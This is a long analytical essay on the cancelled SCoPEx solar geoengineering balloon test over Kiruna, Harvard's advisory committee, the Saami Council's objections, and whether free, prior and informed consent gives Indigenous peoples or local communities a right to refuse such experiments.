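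The flight planned for June 2021 would not have released particles or carried equipment for releasing them. It was meant to test the propellers, winch, power supply, navigation and communications, since very few propelled balloons had ever flown in the stratosphere. The flight was otherwise fairly ordinary, as operators around the world flew more than 300 stratospheric balloons in 2019. A later flight would have released the chalk. The team had not yet chosen a place for that release, but Grist, an American environmental magazine, reported that it would probably be over the American Southwest.

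Some news coverage confused the two flights. Goering (2021) had to correct *Sweden rejects pioneering test of solar geoengineering tech*, which originally reported that the Kiruna flight would release reflective material.

### The Advisory Committee

Harvard set up an independent Advisory Committee for the project in 2019. According to Keutsch Group's *SCoPEx Governance*, the dean of engineering, Frank Doyle, and the vice provost for research, Richard McCullough, established it with help from a search committee of three: Chris Field of Stanford University, Peter Frumhoff of the Union of Concerned Scientists, and Jane Long, who had retired from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The search committee recommended a chair with no significant ties to the research team, then helped the chair recommend the other members. Keutsch was one of several people consulted on the terms of reference.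 The researchers' employer, not the researchers, therefore chose the committee, though their leader had some say in its instructions.

Louise Bedsworth chaired the committee for part of its existence. Its members also included Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, Sikina Jinnah of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Shuchi Talati, who left for the US government in January 2021 and returned as co-chair in 2022. The other members who signed the 2024 article were Michael Kleeman, Robert Lempert, Katharine Mach, Leonard Nurse, Hosea Olayiwola Patrick and Masahiro Sugiyama. Membership changed over the years, and Grist counted nine members in the spring of 2021.

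Their task was to advise Harvard and the team on "if and under what conditions SCoPEx could proceed", according to *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) Advisory Committee Final Report*, a summary by DSG, which Talati founded. The task covered the experiment's scientific quality, its risks and how well the team was managing them, and what kind of public engagement it needed.

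The committee could only advise, but the Keutsch Group promised not to fly without its formal recommendation, so in practice the committee could block a flight. It could not guarantee one, because the Swedish company would decide for itself. The group asked the committee for an answer by 15 February 2021.

The team and the committee had planned to consult the public, in Sweden and globally, once the project reached the flights that would release particles (Dunleavy, 2021, *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*). The platform flight would have had no more physical effect on people in Kiruna than any other balloon. SilverLining, a group that advocates research on solar geoengineering, went further, arguing in its comments to the committee that public engagement should not directly influence decisions about SCoPEx or any other small experiment.

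### The letter of 24 February 2021

The committee had still not announced a decision when a letter arrived from Sweden. The presidents of the Saami Council and the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation signed it, along with leaders of Friends of the Earth Sweden and Greenpeace Sweden. In the letter, published by the Saami Council as *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), they demanded that the committee and the company cancel the flight, and said there were no acceptable reasons for allowing SCoPEx in Sweden or anywhere else. They cited the risk of termination shock and the danger that the technology would weaken efforts to stop using fossil fuels. They also had several complaints about how Harvard had handled the project.

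They objected first that the team had reached an agreement with the company without, as they understood it, applying for permits or talking to the Swedish government, Swedish researchers, civil society or the Sámi. Keith disputed this in *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun* (Kahn and Levien, 2021), saying that the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the government, and that the company was affiliated with the state. The Saami Council replied that the company was not the government, and hiring a state-owned company is a weak form of consultation. Keith may well be right about the Swedish researchers, but the complaint about the Sámi seems to stand, because the only offer to talk that he described came after the council had raised its concerns.

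The signatories also objected to the committee's membership. It had no member from Sweden, where the flight would take place, and almost all its members were American citizens or residents. The signatories put the word "independent" in quotation marks because Harvard had appointed the committee and had included neither affected groups nor outright critics. Talati later said the committee had no Swedish member because Harvard had intended it for an experiment in the United States. Its membership stayed the same when the launch site changed. The committee later advertised for more international members, especially from poorer countries and marginalised groups.

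The signatories also wanted the committee to judge the June flight as part of the whole project, not as a harmless balloon trial, because its direct purpose was to make a later release possible. The Keutsch Group's explanation supports them. It said that it needed the platform flight before the science flight, and that the timing of the second depended on the results of the first. Yet the link was looser than the letter implied, since Harvard expected, when the project ended, to reuse the platform for stratospheric research unrelated to solar geoengineering. The argument also has no natural stopping point. Someone who accepts that the balloon flight is inseparable from a release of two kilograms of chalk could also argue that the release, and the computer models behind it, are inseparable from deployment.

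The most important disagreement was over whether the project had to answer the large questions about solar geoengineering. In its comments on the committee's draft engagement plan, the project team had objected to questions such as whether deployment would be ethical, who should decide on it, whether anyone could govern it, and whether research is a slippery slope towards it. The signatories quoted the team as saying that no single research project should have to answer these questions, that such a requirement would force research to stop, and that other fields had never faced one like it.

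The SCoPEx team has a point. Atmospheric chemists are poorly placed to settle who controls the global climate, and if the team had published an answer, critics could reasonably have questioned its authority to do so. But every project could make the same argument and leave the question to somebody else, and the technology could be ready before anyone had answered it.

The signatories answered that nobody could treat stratospheric aerosol injection like other research because its risks were extraordinary. They said people had to consider the large questions first, in forums much more representative than Harvard's committee, and experiments had to stop in the meantime. But no such forum existed, so waiting for one could easily have stopped the experiments permanently. Some of the large questions also depend on research. A programme that benefited nearly every region would be easier to govern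 than one that caused droughts in some of them, and better models would help to show which to expect.

But two of the questions on the team's list were about research itself. One was whether research creates a moral hazard, meaning that people cut emissions less because they expect a technical fix. The other was whether it leads to deployment. Researchers cannot so easily leave these questions to a future government. Keutsch seems to have accepted this about moral hazard, since he told Dunleavy that his biggest concern about doing the research was that it might discourage people from cutting emissions.

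The letter ended with the condition that nobody should advance research or development of the technology without "full, global consensus on its acceptability". Grist called this an impossibly tall order, which seems right. Taken literally, the condition would let any one government, or perhaps any one person, stop the research. It therefore favors opponents of the research, who need no one else's agreement to block it. Grist noted that surveys had found people in China, India and the Philippines more open to the technology than people in richer countries. This doesn't mean that they wanted this balloon test, but it suggests that the signatories could not speak for the world.

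The case for the condition is stronger if research does lead to lock-in, as the signatories feared. The flight over Kiruna was about as reversible as an experiment can be, so that case depends on how strongly the flight would have committed anyone to what came next.

### Who stopped the flight

On 7 March the Swedish Space Corporation (SSC) explained how it would decide, in *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021). The company would consider the flight only if the committee recommended it. After that, "SSC will make the final decision", and it would fly only if the flight was legal and ethically appropriate. The company had begun talking to Swedish authorities and experts, but did not yet know whether there would be a flight.

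The company and the committee both announced their decisions on Wednesday 31 March 2021. The company said it would not conduct the flight planned for the summer. The committee recommended suspending equipment flights in Sweden until it could make a final recommendation based on public engagement there, and it expected this to delay the launch until 2022. Some later accounts date the suspension to April, including Kahn and Levien's *Indigenous Group Petitions Harvard to Shut Down Controversial Geoengineering Project*. But Kahn and Levien's article from the week of the announcements gives the day as Wednesday, as does Goering's article, dated 31 March.

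Accounts also differ on who made the decision. The company said it had acted "in agreement with Harvard", and Fountain and Flavelle's *Test Flight for Sunlight-Blocking Research Is Canceled* reported that Harvard's advisory panel had agreed. The Saami Council called it a joint decision of the company and Harvard. *SCoPEx*, an entry on the solar geoengineering information website SRM360, attributes the cancellation to the Swedish government and calls the Saami Council's role a matter of speculation. The government owned the company, which may explain the confusion, but the company presented the decision as its own.

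The company and the committee also gave different reasons. AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) quotes the company as saying that the scientific community was divided over geoengineering. The committee wanted engagement with Swedes and the Sámi before any SCoPEx research took place in Sweden. Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* (2021), a statement from campaigners against the test, credits the Saami Council, Swedish civil society and researchers with stopping the flight.

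The committee and the company could each have stopped the flight alone. The objectors had no such power, but they were probably the main reason the committee refused. Before their letter, the committee had planned no public engagement for this stage. Grist reported that people expected it to approve the flight, and Gerrard admitted to the magazine that the committee "had not anticipated the objections that would be raised in Sweden". The company's reasons are less clear. It had also heard from the objectors, but it was consulting scientists who disagreed with one another, and it might have pulled out whatever the committee did.

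Harvard's researchers seem to have accepted the decision rather than brought it about. Keith told Grist he was frustrated. The Keutsch Group said it fully supported the suspension and would listen closely during the engagement that followed.

As with SPICE, protesters influenced a decision that they had no recognised right to make. The committee took the new position that people in Sweden should be heard before a flight that would release nothing, but it did not give them the right to refuse it. When Grist asked what level of support the project would need, and from whom, Gerrard replied, "We haven't crossed that bridge yet."

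The purpose of a consultation is unclear if nobody has decided which answers would end the project. Goering reported that the team would spend the coming months trying to win over opinion in Sweden, which sounds different from listening. The Saami Council turned down an invitation to talk about the flight, and in June it joined other Indigenous organisations in asking Harvard to shut the project down. Frumhoff, who had helped select the committee, thought the council had already given its answer and said that asking again "seems disrespectful."

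### The end of SCoPEx and the lessons people drew

No flight took place in 2022 either, nor did the public engagement. Harvard vice provosts Shaw and Stock wrote in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the research team told the committee in August 2023 it had suspended work. On 18 March 2024 the university announced that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment, and the committee published its final report and disbanded.

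Keutsch explained that it felt like "time to focus on other innovative research avenues". He added that the field had changed a great deal and opened up new collaborations. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*, which carried his comments, blamed opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous people for the failure to conduct any field tests. That opposition explains most of what happened in 2021, but it is less clear that it explains why the project ended. Keith had said that the flight could move to the United States, and the public explanations don't account for why it never did. Harvard's solar geoengineering programme continued.

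Most of the lessons committee members drew were about timing. Talati thought Harvard had created the committee too late, after the team had designed the experiment. Bedsworth agreed in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, writing that the committee could not influence the project's early choices and that outsiders saw it as an afterthought or, at worst, a way to justify the experiment. The committee and the researchers also struggled over basic questions, such as which of them should run the public engagement.

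Jinnah told UC Santa Cruz (2024) that engagement should change as a project advances. Early on, researchers would tell people about the idea and collect first reactions. As an outdoor experiment came closer, they would develop the plans with the communities it would affect. The final report recommends starting as early as possible, including social scientists, not assuming what local people will worry about, and having a plan for responding to their concerns. Any future experiment would undergo five reviews, covering its engagement, safety, finances, legality and scientific merit.

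Keutsch also wished he had looked for collaborators sooner. He told Dunleavy that he had hesitated to approach scientists around the world because it seemed "really pretentious" to invite them to join an experiment that might not work. His reason was considerate, but it meant that people elsewhere heard about SCoPEx when most of the choices had already been made.

Starting earlier would have dealt with the complaint about dialogue, and probably with the one about the committee's membership, but it would not have satisfied people who rejected the experiment everywhere. In its closing statement, the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) recommended a robust engagement process with the communities where any future launch might take place. But the main objections in the letter were about the world's climate, and a resident of Kiruna has no more claim to a say in that than a farmer in the Sahel. Moving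 the flight elsewhere, as Frumhoff wanted, would have respected the Saami Council's refusal to host it but would not have answered the rest of the Council's argument.

Bedsworth quotes one of the project's lead investigators, whom she does not name, as saying that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". The Commons committee had warned in 2010 that a ban could drive tests into secrecy, but this investigator was considering more secrecy even without a ban. SCoPEx had published its plans, its funding policies and its promises on patents, and had submitted to a committee that could stop it. Make Sunsets did none of this before it launched its first balloons in 2022.

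Jinnah and colleagues argue that setting standardised or centralised rules before a project begins could reduce these tensions. With a shared standard, each team would also not have to design its own committee.

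## Free, prior and informed consent and the right to refuse

Harvard's committee decided that people in Sweden should be heard before the balloon flew from Kiruna, but it never decided whether they could refuse. Indigenous rights law deals with a similar question when outsiders want to build mines, dams or wind farms. Its standard is free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), which requires outsiders to seek a people's agreement without coercion, in advance and with full information. Later accounts of SCoPEx tend to overstate both what the law required and how much the Saami Council relied on it.

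### What the law requires

The main text is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP), which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. It uses the phrase several times without defining it. A UN workshop in 2005 had already set out what the words usually mean:

- *Free*: nobody coerces, intimidates or manipulates the people concerned.
- *Prior*: the request comes well before anyone authorises or starts the activity, and leaves the people time to decide in their own way.
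- *Informed*: they learn the purpose, size, duration and location of the activity, its likely effects, and whether anyone could reverse it.
- *Consent*: they can agree or withhold agreement.

The consent is collective. A people gives it through its own representative institutions, so signatures from individual residents would not be enough.

Article 19 of the declaration covers laws and administrative measures that may affect Indigenous peoples, and Article 32 covers projects affecting their lands, territories and other resources. Under both, states must consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. This requires them to try to get consent, so a state that consults honestly, fails to get agreement and goes ahead has arguably complied, as have researchers who don't get the consent that the Oxford Principles say they should "ideally" obtain. Article 29 is stricter. It requires states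 to ensure that nobody stores or disposes of hazardous materials on Indigenous land without consent, so a refusal is binding.

In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, offered a way to reconcile these articles. He thought the declaration gave no general power of veto, but that a significant, direct impact on a people's life or territory created a strong presumption against proceeding without consent. On that reading, a mine that would destroy a herd's winter pasture probably needs consent, while a balloon that carries only its own equipment probably does not. Even the later release would probably not fall under Article 29, since releasing two kilograms of chalk at an altitude of 20 kilometres is not much like dumping toxic waste.

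Sweden voted for the declaration, but a General Assembly declaration is not a treaty, and the Swedish representative said at the time that Article 19 did not entail a collective right of veto. The most directly relevant treaty is Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), from 1989. Its Article 6 requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples with the aim of reaching agreement or consent, so governments must again seek agreement but need not obtain it. Norway ratified the convention in 1990, but Sweden has not. The Nordic countries also negotiated a Sámi convention but had not ratified it by May 2020, according to the Saami Council's *Factsheet rights of the Sámi people* (2022).

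In March 2022, a year after the cancelled flight, a Swedish law took effect that requires the government and its agencies to consult Sámi representatives on matters of particular importance to the Sámi. The talks can end when the parties agree or when either party declares that agreement is impossible. The law applies to public authorities, so it probably would not have covered a contract between a state-owned company and an American university.

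The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds Sweden, and its Article 27 protects the right of minorities to practise their own culture. Courts have used it to protect reindeer herding. In October 2021 Norway's Supreme Court found that the state had violated Sámi rights by permitting a wind farm at Fosen. The Saami Council's *Annual Report 2021* counts the case among the year's successes, but the turbines were already standing, and the Council expected to go on supporting the herders until the state complied. The herders could point to lost pasture, whereas nobody could have shown a comparable loss from one balloon flight.

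Harvard was bound even less, because UNDRIP addresses states and Harvard is a private university. In 2021 the asset manager BlackRock said that it expected companies to obtain FPIC anyway, and some companies promise it in their policies. Native News Online found that such policies mostly fall short of the UN standard and are not legally binding. So there is a good case that somebody should have consulted the Sámi before the flight, but only a weak case that the Sámi had a legal right to veto it.

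### Who invoked consent over SCoPEx

The February 2021 letter objected to the lack of any dialogue with the Sámi, but it mentioned neither FPIC nor the UN declaration. The letter that Indigenous organisations sent to Harvard in June does not use the phrase FPIC either. Grist reported in 2025 that the Council had accused Harvard of violating the right to FPIC and had reminded the university of the Sámi people's right to decide about resources, including the air. Neither letter makes that accusation, though Council members may well have made it elsewhere. The Council's vice-president, Åsa Larsson Blind, told Grist that citing UNDRIP "builds legitimacy".

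Tom Goldtooth made this claim most directly. He is executive director of the Indigenous Environmental Network, an American organisation that had alerted the Saami Council to the flight. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study of the Council's intervention, quotes him at a webinar in June 2021. He said that under UNDRIP Indigenous peoples in every region, including Sweden, had a right to FPIC and to give their consent to "these kinds of projects".

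The Indigenous Environmental Network (2024) repeated the charge when SCoPEx ended, and described an earlier plan to fly near Tucson, Arizona, in 2017. By its account, a local Indigenous organisation told the traditional leaders of the O'otham people about the plan. The guardians of their sacred sites replied that nobody had informed them about the experiment and that they "could not consent" to it on any O'otham lands. The network believes that this rejection stopped the flights.

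The word "could" is a problem for FPIC, which is based on the assumption that a people might say yes if asked properly. The guardians seem to have meant that no procedure would help, because the experiment itself was wrong. Panganga Pungowiyi, an organiser for the network, said something similar about another project, which had tested reflective beads near Utqiagvik in Alaska. Sierra Club's *Can Geoengineers Learn to Work With Indigenous Communities?* reports both her complaint that the testers had violated FPIC and her view that the earth, sky and ice can heal themselves if people "just stop messing with them". If that is right, people would still have refused after better consultation, though they would have been better informed.

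Legal commentators applied FPIC to the Kiruna flight within weeks of its cancellation. In The Arctic Institute's *Sámi Council Resistance to SCoPEX Highlights the Complex Questions Surrounding Geoengineering* (2021), Aaron Cooper, a doctoral researcher in law, described two readings of FPIC. It can mean consultation, which he warned often becomes a box-ticking exercise in sharing information. His example was Storheia, part of the Fosen wind development, where construction continued over the herders' objections. Or it can mean handing over part of the power to decide, which he thought might secure better participation when so much about geoengineering is uncertain. He did not say how much power to hand over, and it is hard to share a decision when the only options are to fly or not to fly.

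### The letter of June 2021

The second letter has had less attention than the first, although it had far more Indigenous support. It is dated 4 June 2021. The Saami Council then collected signatures before sending it to Harvard. According to the Council's annual report, 37 Indigenous organisations supported it, from all seven regions into which the UN groups Indigenous peoples.

In the Saami Council's *Indigenous Peoples call on Harvard to shut down the SCoPEx project* (2021), the signatories wrote that they did not approve of "legitimizing development towards solar geoengineering technology", nor of anyone carrying it out "in or above our lands, territories and skies, nor in any ecosystems anywhere". A people that refuses an experiment on its own land is acting rather like a householder who decides what happens at home, but refusing it in any ecosystem anywhere also means refusing on behalf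 of places where other people live.

Their main reason was that manipulating the climate contradicted their understanding of how to live with nature, so the technology was not part of their "chosen future". They added that it would leave the causes of climate change untouched, and that a small group of experts in rich countries was developing it with billionaires' money. They also argued that a global conversation had to come before any test, citing a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity that they called a de facto moratorium on geoengineering.

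One of their factual claims is misleading. They warned that experiments in the Arctic risked disrupting the monsoons and endangering food and water for two billion people. A large, sustained programme that injects particles into only one hemisphere does carry that risk. A plume holding two kilograms of chalk could not disrupt the monsoons, and the platform flight would have released nothing. The warning could easily lead a reader to think that the Kiruna flight itself threatened harvests in India, but this does not undermine the objection to the technology.

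The letter also briefly addresses who decides. The signatories wrote that some people might think one of the biggest questions was who determines when such interventions are justified. They answered that investing in extreme technical fixes avoids the changes that justice requires. For them, choosing the world's temperature would be wrong even if the procedure were fair.

According to Kahn and Levien, the committee's coordinator, Sally Klimp, replied that the committee was designing a "public global dialogue" that would emphasise listening to historically marginalised and climate-vulnerable communities. This was a reasonable offer to people who wanted a say in how the research went ahead, but it did little to address the request to stop it.

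### Larsson Blind's account

Larsson Blind, who belongs to a reindeer-herding family, gave the fullest explanation of the Council's reasons more than a year later, in October 2022. She spoke to the Carnegie Climate Governance Initiative (C2G), which published the conversation as *An interview with Åsa Larsson Blind, Vice-President of the Saami Council* (2022).

She did not think the test, which she called "very limited", would have harmed the local environment. The Council objected because the flight was plainly part of developing solar geoengineering; local harm, she said, "was not the reason". The Council's petition had also conceded that the test might have little or no impact, but called it a first step towards making the technology legitimate.

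She said the Council spoke up because the Sámi would "also be affected" by the technology and felt a responsibility to contribute as one people among others, "not because we would be more affected". Many of the Council's supporters have made stronger claims on its behalf. *Dimming the midnight sun?*, for example, argues that Indigenous peoples are uniquely vulnerable to any environmental changes from geoengineering.

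The interviewer then asked whether local people have a greater right to say no to an experiment that could have global consequences, and how to balance the concerns of the Sámi against the needs of people in tropical countries. Larsson Blind neither claimed nor denied such a right. She said the way to balance these interests was to include the "different voices and peoples concerned" in the decision. She wanted this to happen in existing global forums, which would need to become more inclusive. She complained that Indigenous peoples still spend much of their time there arguing for the right to take part.

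Her answer fits the February letter's demand for worldwide consensus better than it fits FPIC. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the Council had exercised a veto. The Council, with many allies, had publicly refused to approve the project, but it could do that without claiming that nobody may proceed until it approved. Two bodies with the power to stop the flight then stopped it.

She told Grist that the Harvard researchers had probably not ignored the Sámi on purpose and did not know that they needed to ask. But she added that it takes little research to learn that Kiruna is in Sápmi.

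### Consent as a territorial right

There are three rather different arguments for giving the Sámi, or anyone else, a right to refuse an experiment like SCoPEx. The simplest starts from land:

1. A people has authority over what outsiders do in its territory.
2. Harvard wanted to launch a balloon from Sápmi and fly it above Sápmi.
3. Harvard therefore needed the agreement of the Sámi.

The argument works well for a harmless test, because authority over a place does not depend on damage. A garden's owner can object to a stranger picnicking there even if the stranger leaves it spotless. So the Sámi's objection would stand even if Harvard proved that the balloon posed no risk.

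Free, prior and informed consent is harder to apply to the sky than to land. Airlines fly over Sápmi every day without asking the Sámi, and international law gives states control of their airspace. The signatories of the June letter claimed their "skies" as well as their lands. That claim may deserve more recognition than it gets, but a launch site and a landing area on the ground are a firmer basis for requiring consent than a plume 20 kilometres up.

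The land beneath the flights also matters because balloon projects need wide, thinly populated country where nothing will land on a house, and much of that country is Indigenous land. The Indigenous Environmental Network accuses SCoPEx of having "consistently targeted" Indigenous territories. "Targeted" implies intent, for which there is little evidence, but sensible safety rules could produce the same pattern without it. If each project looks separately for an empty place, the same peoples will be asked for consent repeatedly or not asked at all.

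The territorial argument cannot support refusing SCoPEx everywhere, because the Sámi's authority over Sápmi does not extend to other places, such as New Mexico. This helps people in hot countries who might want the research, since they could host it themselves. They would lose something from a refusal at Esrange if it were the only suitable site in the world. Harvard did have trouble finding another site, but the problem was launch schedules.

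### Consent as a remedy for colonial exclusion

Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher who has worked with dozens of tribes on climate planning, has written most fully about Indigenous consent to solar geoengineering. He began in 2012, nearly a decade before the Kiruna dispute, with a chapter whose abstract appears in Turtle Talk's *Kyle Whyte on Indigenous Peoples and Solar Radiation Management*.

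Whyte objected that the argument for research as the lesser of two evils leaves no room for dissent. Its supporters say that governments are cutting emissions too slowly, that unchecked warming would be worse than solar geoengineering, and that scientists should therefore start studying how the technology works. Whyte argued that if research is treated as the only way to avoid something worse, anyone who opposes it must be choosing the worse thing, so their refusal does not count. He thought the argument resembled one that people have used throughout history to silence Indigenous peoples.

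Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist at the Carnegie Institution, made a version of the lesser-evil argument to Dunleavy in 2021, saying that the world might one day urgently need solar geoengineering. He may be right, but the argument can be sound about the risks and still be a bad reason for not asking people. Similarly, a doctor who is certain that an operation will save a patient's life has an excellent reason to recommend it but still needs the patient's consent.

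Whyte also complained that the few existing proposals for consulting Indigenous peoples would have consulted them only after scientists had planned the research, or even begun it. He wrote that consent after the fact "is meaningless". He proposed requiring that Indigenous peoples help design the process through which they would consent or refuse, and that researchers treat them as sovereigns of their territories, even where the state does not. The Harvard committee's plan for 2021 met neither requirement, because the committee had designed the consultation without the Sámi and planned it for a later flight.

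In *Indigeneity in Geoengineering Discourses* (2018), Whyte became more doubtful about the question of consent. He noticed that scholars kept asking whether Indigenous peoples accepted geoengineering, but mostly treated the answers as evidence for or against positions they already held. He replied that Indigenous peoples never consented to the colonial order in which geoengineering came to look necessary. He quotes an Alaska Native interviewee from a study by Wylie Carr and Christopher Preston. The interviewee explained that many coastal villages now at risk from climate change are there because the US Bureau of Indian Affairs settled people at sites that barges could reach. Before that, the people had moved with the seasons. Asking such a village whether it consents to geoengineering ignores the government's role in putting it at risk.

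One can build an argument for a right of refusal on this history:

1. Colonial states took land from Indigenous peoples and shut them out of decisions, and this helped to make them vulnerable to climate change.
2. The institutions that would now decide on solar geoengineering still largely shut them out. The United Nations, for instance, does not admit Indigenous peoples as members.
3. A hearing in such institutions is easy to ignore, whereas a refusal with legal force is not.
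4. Indigenous peoples should therefore have a right to refuse, as a remedy for the exclusion.

Whyte supplies most of the history but does not draw this conclusion. He wants people to deal with colonialism directly, through treaty rights, land and recognition, and he suspects that debating consent to one technology may help everyone avoid doing so.

The argument does explain why a people might refuse a harmless test. *Dimming the midnight sun?* reports that Indigenous peoples have learned from mines and dams that once a developer has spent money on a project, consultation often means being told about a decision that has already been made. The best chance to stop a project therefore comes early, and the sensible policy is to say no when in doubt. For people with that experience, the platform flight was the best time to object to SCoPEx, even though a chemist would consider it the least objectionable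 part.

A wrong by the Swedish state seems to call for a remedy from that state, such as secure grazing rights or a real say over mines. It is less clear why the wrong should entitle the Sámi to stop research that people in Bangladesh, itself a former colony, might want. Joshua Horton and David Keith, whom Whyte quotes at length, argue that rich countries have a duty to research solar geoengineering because poor countries will suffer most from warming. They think opponents of research would make the global South bear the consequences of a political agenda formed elsewhere.

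Whyte replies that poverty is only part of what makes people vulnerable, and that Indigenous peoples have been asking for other remedies for generations. Both points seem right, but they do not fully answer the objection. A farmer facing lethal heat may want both land reform and the research. If past exclusion gives people a stronger claim, she has one too, and the argument gives no way to decide whose claim should prevail when two formerly colonised peoples disagree.

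### Consent owed to everyone affected

The last argument drops both territory and history:

1. Nobody may change the basic conditions of other people's lives without their consent.
2. Solar geoengineering would change those conditions for everyone.
3. Everyone must therefore consent to it.

Larsson Blind's remark that the Sámi would "also be affected" and the February letter's "full, global consensus" both fit the argument that people have a claim because deployment would affect them. This argument is awkward for the Council. Since deployment would affect everyone, it makes the Sámi's claim exactly as strong as anyone else's, and the planned balloon launch from Kiruna does not strengthen it.

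The flight itself would not have changed anyone's living conditions, so it needed no one's consent unless a step towards deployment counts as part of deployment. In that case, it needed everyone's consent. Either way, the people of northern Sweden had no veto that others lacked.

Whyte accepts that it would be impossible to get everyone's direct consent, and mentions that some philosophers have turned to tacit or implicit consent instead. That is a much weaker standard, since a person who has never heard of stratospheric aerosols could be counted as having agreed to them. The consent argument also assumes that not having a programme needs no one's permission. People in the hottest countries did not consent to the warming they already live with, and they might reasonably ask why cooling should need unanimous consent.

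Some Indigenous advocates have their own reason to be wary of extending the right to consent to everyone. FPIC protects peoples with a distinct legal status and collective rights to land. In a paper for a UN expert group, Ole Kaunga warns that states can sidestep FPIC and its legal duties when negotiators merge Indigenous peoples with other categories. If "consent" came to mean a right that everyone on Earth holds but no one can exercise, a herding district would find it harder to invoke consent against a wind farm.

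In *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change* (2023), Mathias Risse, a political philosopher at Harvard, suggested a different reason for listening to Indigenous peoples in particular. Only people alive today can take part in a decision that will bind later generations, and he thinks that engaging with the ecological outlook common among Indigenous groups is the best available substitute for hearing from future people. Larsson Blind's description of Sámi culture as thinking seven generations back and seven forward partly fits this view. Risse's argument supports giving Indigenous peoples a hearing, but it doesn't obviously support giving them a veto, and he himself concluded that research into stratospheric aerosol injection should continue. It also values Indigenous peoples for their usefulness in someone else's debate, which was one of Whyte's complaints.

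### Who speaks for a people

All three arguments depend on somebody being able to give or refuse consent for a whole people. The Saami Council has a better claim than most organisations to speak for the Sámi. It dates from 1956, brings together nine Sámi associations in four countries, and takes its 15 members from a conference that meets every four years. But it is a non-governmental organisation, and Norway, Sweden and Finland also have elected Sámi Parliaments. The parliaments and the Council made a joint statement to a UN forum in April 2026 (Sámi Parliament, 2026). When they agree, it hardly matters which one a researcher asks. If a parliament had approved the flight after the Council rejected it, Harvard would have had to choose which decision to follow, and would have been tempted to follow the approval.

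In 2012 a company put iron into the ocean off Haida Gwaii, an archipelago in British Columbia, to feed plankton, partly in the hope of reviving the salmon. Only one of the two Haida band councils on the islands had approved the project. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?*, many Haida rejected the experiment, and the council that approved it did not express the majority's opinion. The company could still truthfully say that it had Indigenous consent. Whyte adds that the salmon were declining partly because of land dispossession and damaged habitats, so the consent came from a community in trouble that had been asking for other solutions for decades. It is at least doubtful that such consent is "free" in the sense of FPIC, though it would be patronising to assume that a council in difficulty cannot make up its own mind.

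Whyte explains that the United States federal government recognises 573 tribes and leaves out many others. It also imposed forms of government on many recognised tribes to make resource extraction easier, and some citizens of those tribes do not feel represented by them. Researchers who ask only the officially recognised body may therefore be asking an institution that a colonial government designed, but an activist group they ask instead may be unelected.

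Indigenous views on geoengineering also vary more than the 37 signatures suggest. Whyte cites a 2012 UN report that found little support for geoengineering among Indigenous and local communities and strong reluctance to see large outdoor experiments. But not all of these communities wanted a total ban or an end to modelling, and some thought research would be useful. Carr and Preston also heard diverse answers in their interviews in Alaska, Kenya and the Solomon Islands. Busch, Krupa and Harding (2025) conclude that equitable discussions need a range of Indigenous voices.

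Environmental groups are not a reliable guide to those views either, even when they sign the same letters as Indigenous organisations. Greenpeace Sweden signed a letter with the Saami Council in February 2021, but Greenpeace's earlier campaign against sealing had helped destroy the market many Inuit depended on. Environmental organisations have also backed wind farms that Sámi herders oppose.

Problems of representation are not unique to Indigenous peoples. Governments that speak for whole countries at the United Nations often represent them badly, and few people conclude that those countries should have no say. The disputes do suggest that a researcher should not pick the representative. Whyte's proposal that Indigenous peoples help to design the process deals with this better than FPIC alone, because they could decide among themselves who will speak for them before anyone asks for their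 consent.

### Alameda and the case for a local veto

In 2024, the city of Alameda stopped a University of Washington study that sprayed sea salt into the air. The researchers were working on marine cloud brightening, a form of solar geoengineering in which salt particles would make low clouds over the sea reflect more sunlight. The study was meant to show how the spray behaved in real sea air, not to brighten any clouds.

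City officials, who had not known about the study in advance, halted it in May. The city's consultants then found no measurable health risk to people nearby. In June the council still voted unanimously against letting the spraying resume, and several members complained about how little the researchers had told them.

As in Kiruna, the physical danger was negligible, the researchers had treated a small test as a technical matter, and local people heard about it late. But the city controls its waterfront and has an elected council, so its refusal had legal force without anyone invoking human rights. The Saami Council, by contrast, had to persuade a committee in America and a company in Sweden. A city of fewer than 80,000 people had a firmer right to stop a sea-spray test than the Sámi had to stop a balloon flight over their homeland, which is an argument for strengthening the Sámi's position.

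Alameda's refusal also covered only the use of the city's waterfront. Nobody thought the councillors had decided for humanity whether to brighten clouds. A local veto is easiest to defend when it is limited in this way. The people who live with a project, and who would have to deal with anything that went wrong, can decline to host it without first showing that the risk is large or settling the ethics of deployment.

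A community's consent has the same limits as its refusal. In 2020 Australian researchers tested cloud brightening at the Great Barrier Reef after seeking the consent of the Manduburra, the traditional owners of the area, who sent an observer. That consent made the experiment more legitimate, but it would be absurd to treat it as permission from the rest of the world to brighten clouds over the Pacific. For the same reason, it is hard to see how the Sámi could refuse on everyone's behalf.

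The reef experiment also weakens the objection that local vetoes would make research impossible. Some communities will agree if researchers ask early and offer them a real part in the work. Others will still refuse, and the researchers will then lose time and perhaps a good site.

A more serious objection is that researchers who meet a refusal can go somewhere else. According to the Indigenous Environmental Network, SCoPEx came to Sweden after Indigenous opposition in Arizona, and Keith later talked of moving it back to the United States. If only some places can refuse, experiments will tend to end up where residents have the fewest rights or the least information. Giving every host community the right to refuse could remedy this, but each could protect only its own land, and a farmer on the other side of the world would still have no say over an experiment that a town had agreed to host.

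## Acting alone, voting and vetoes

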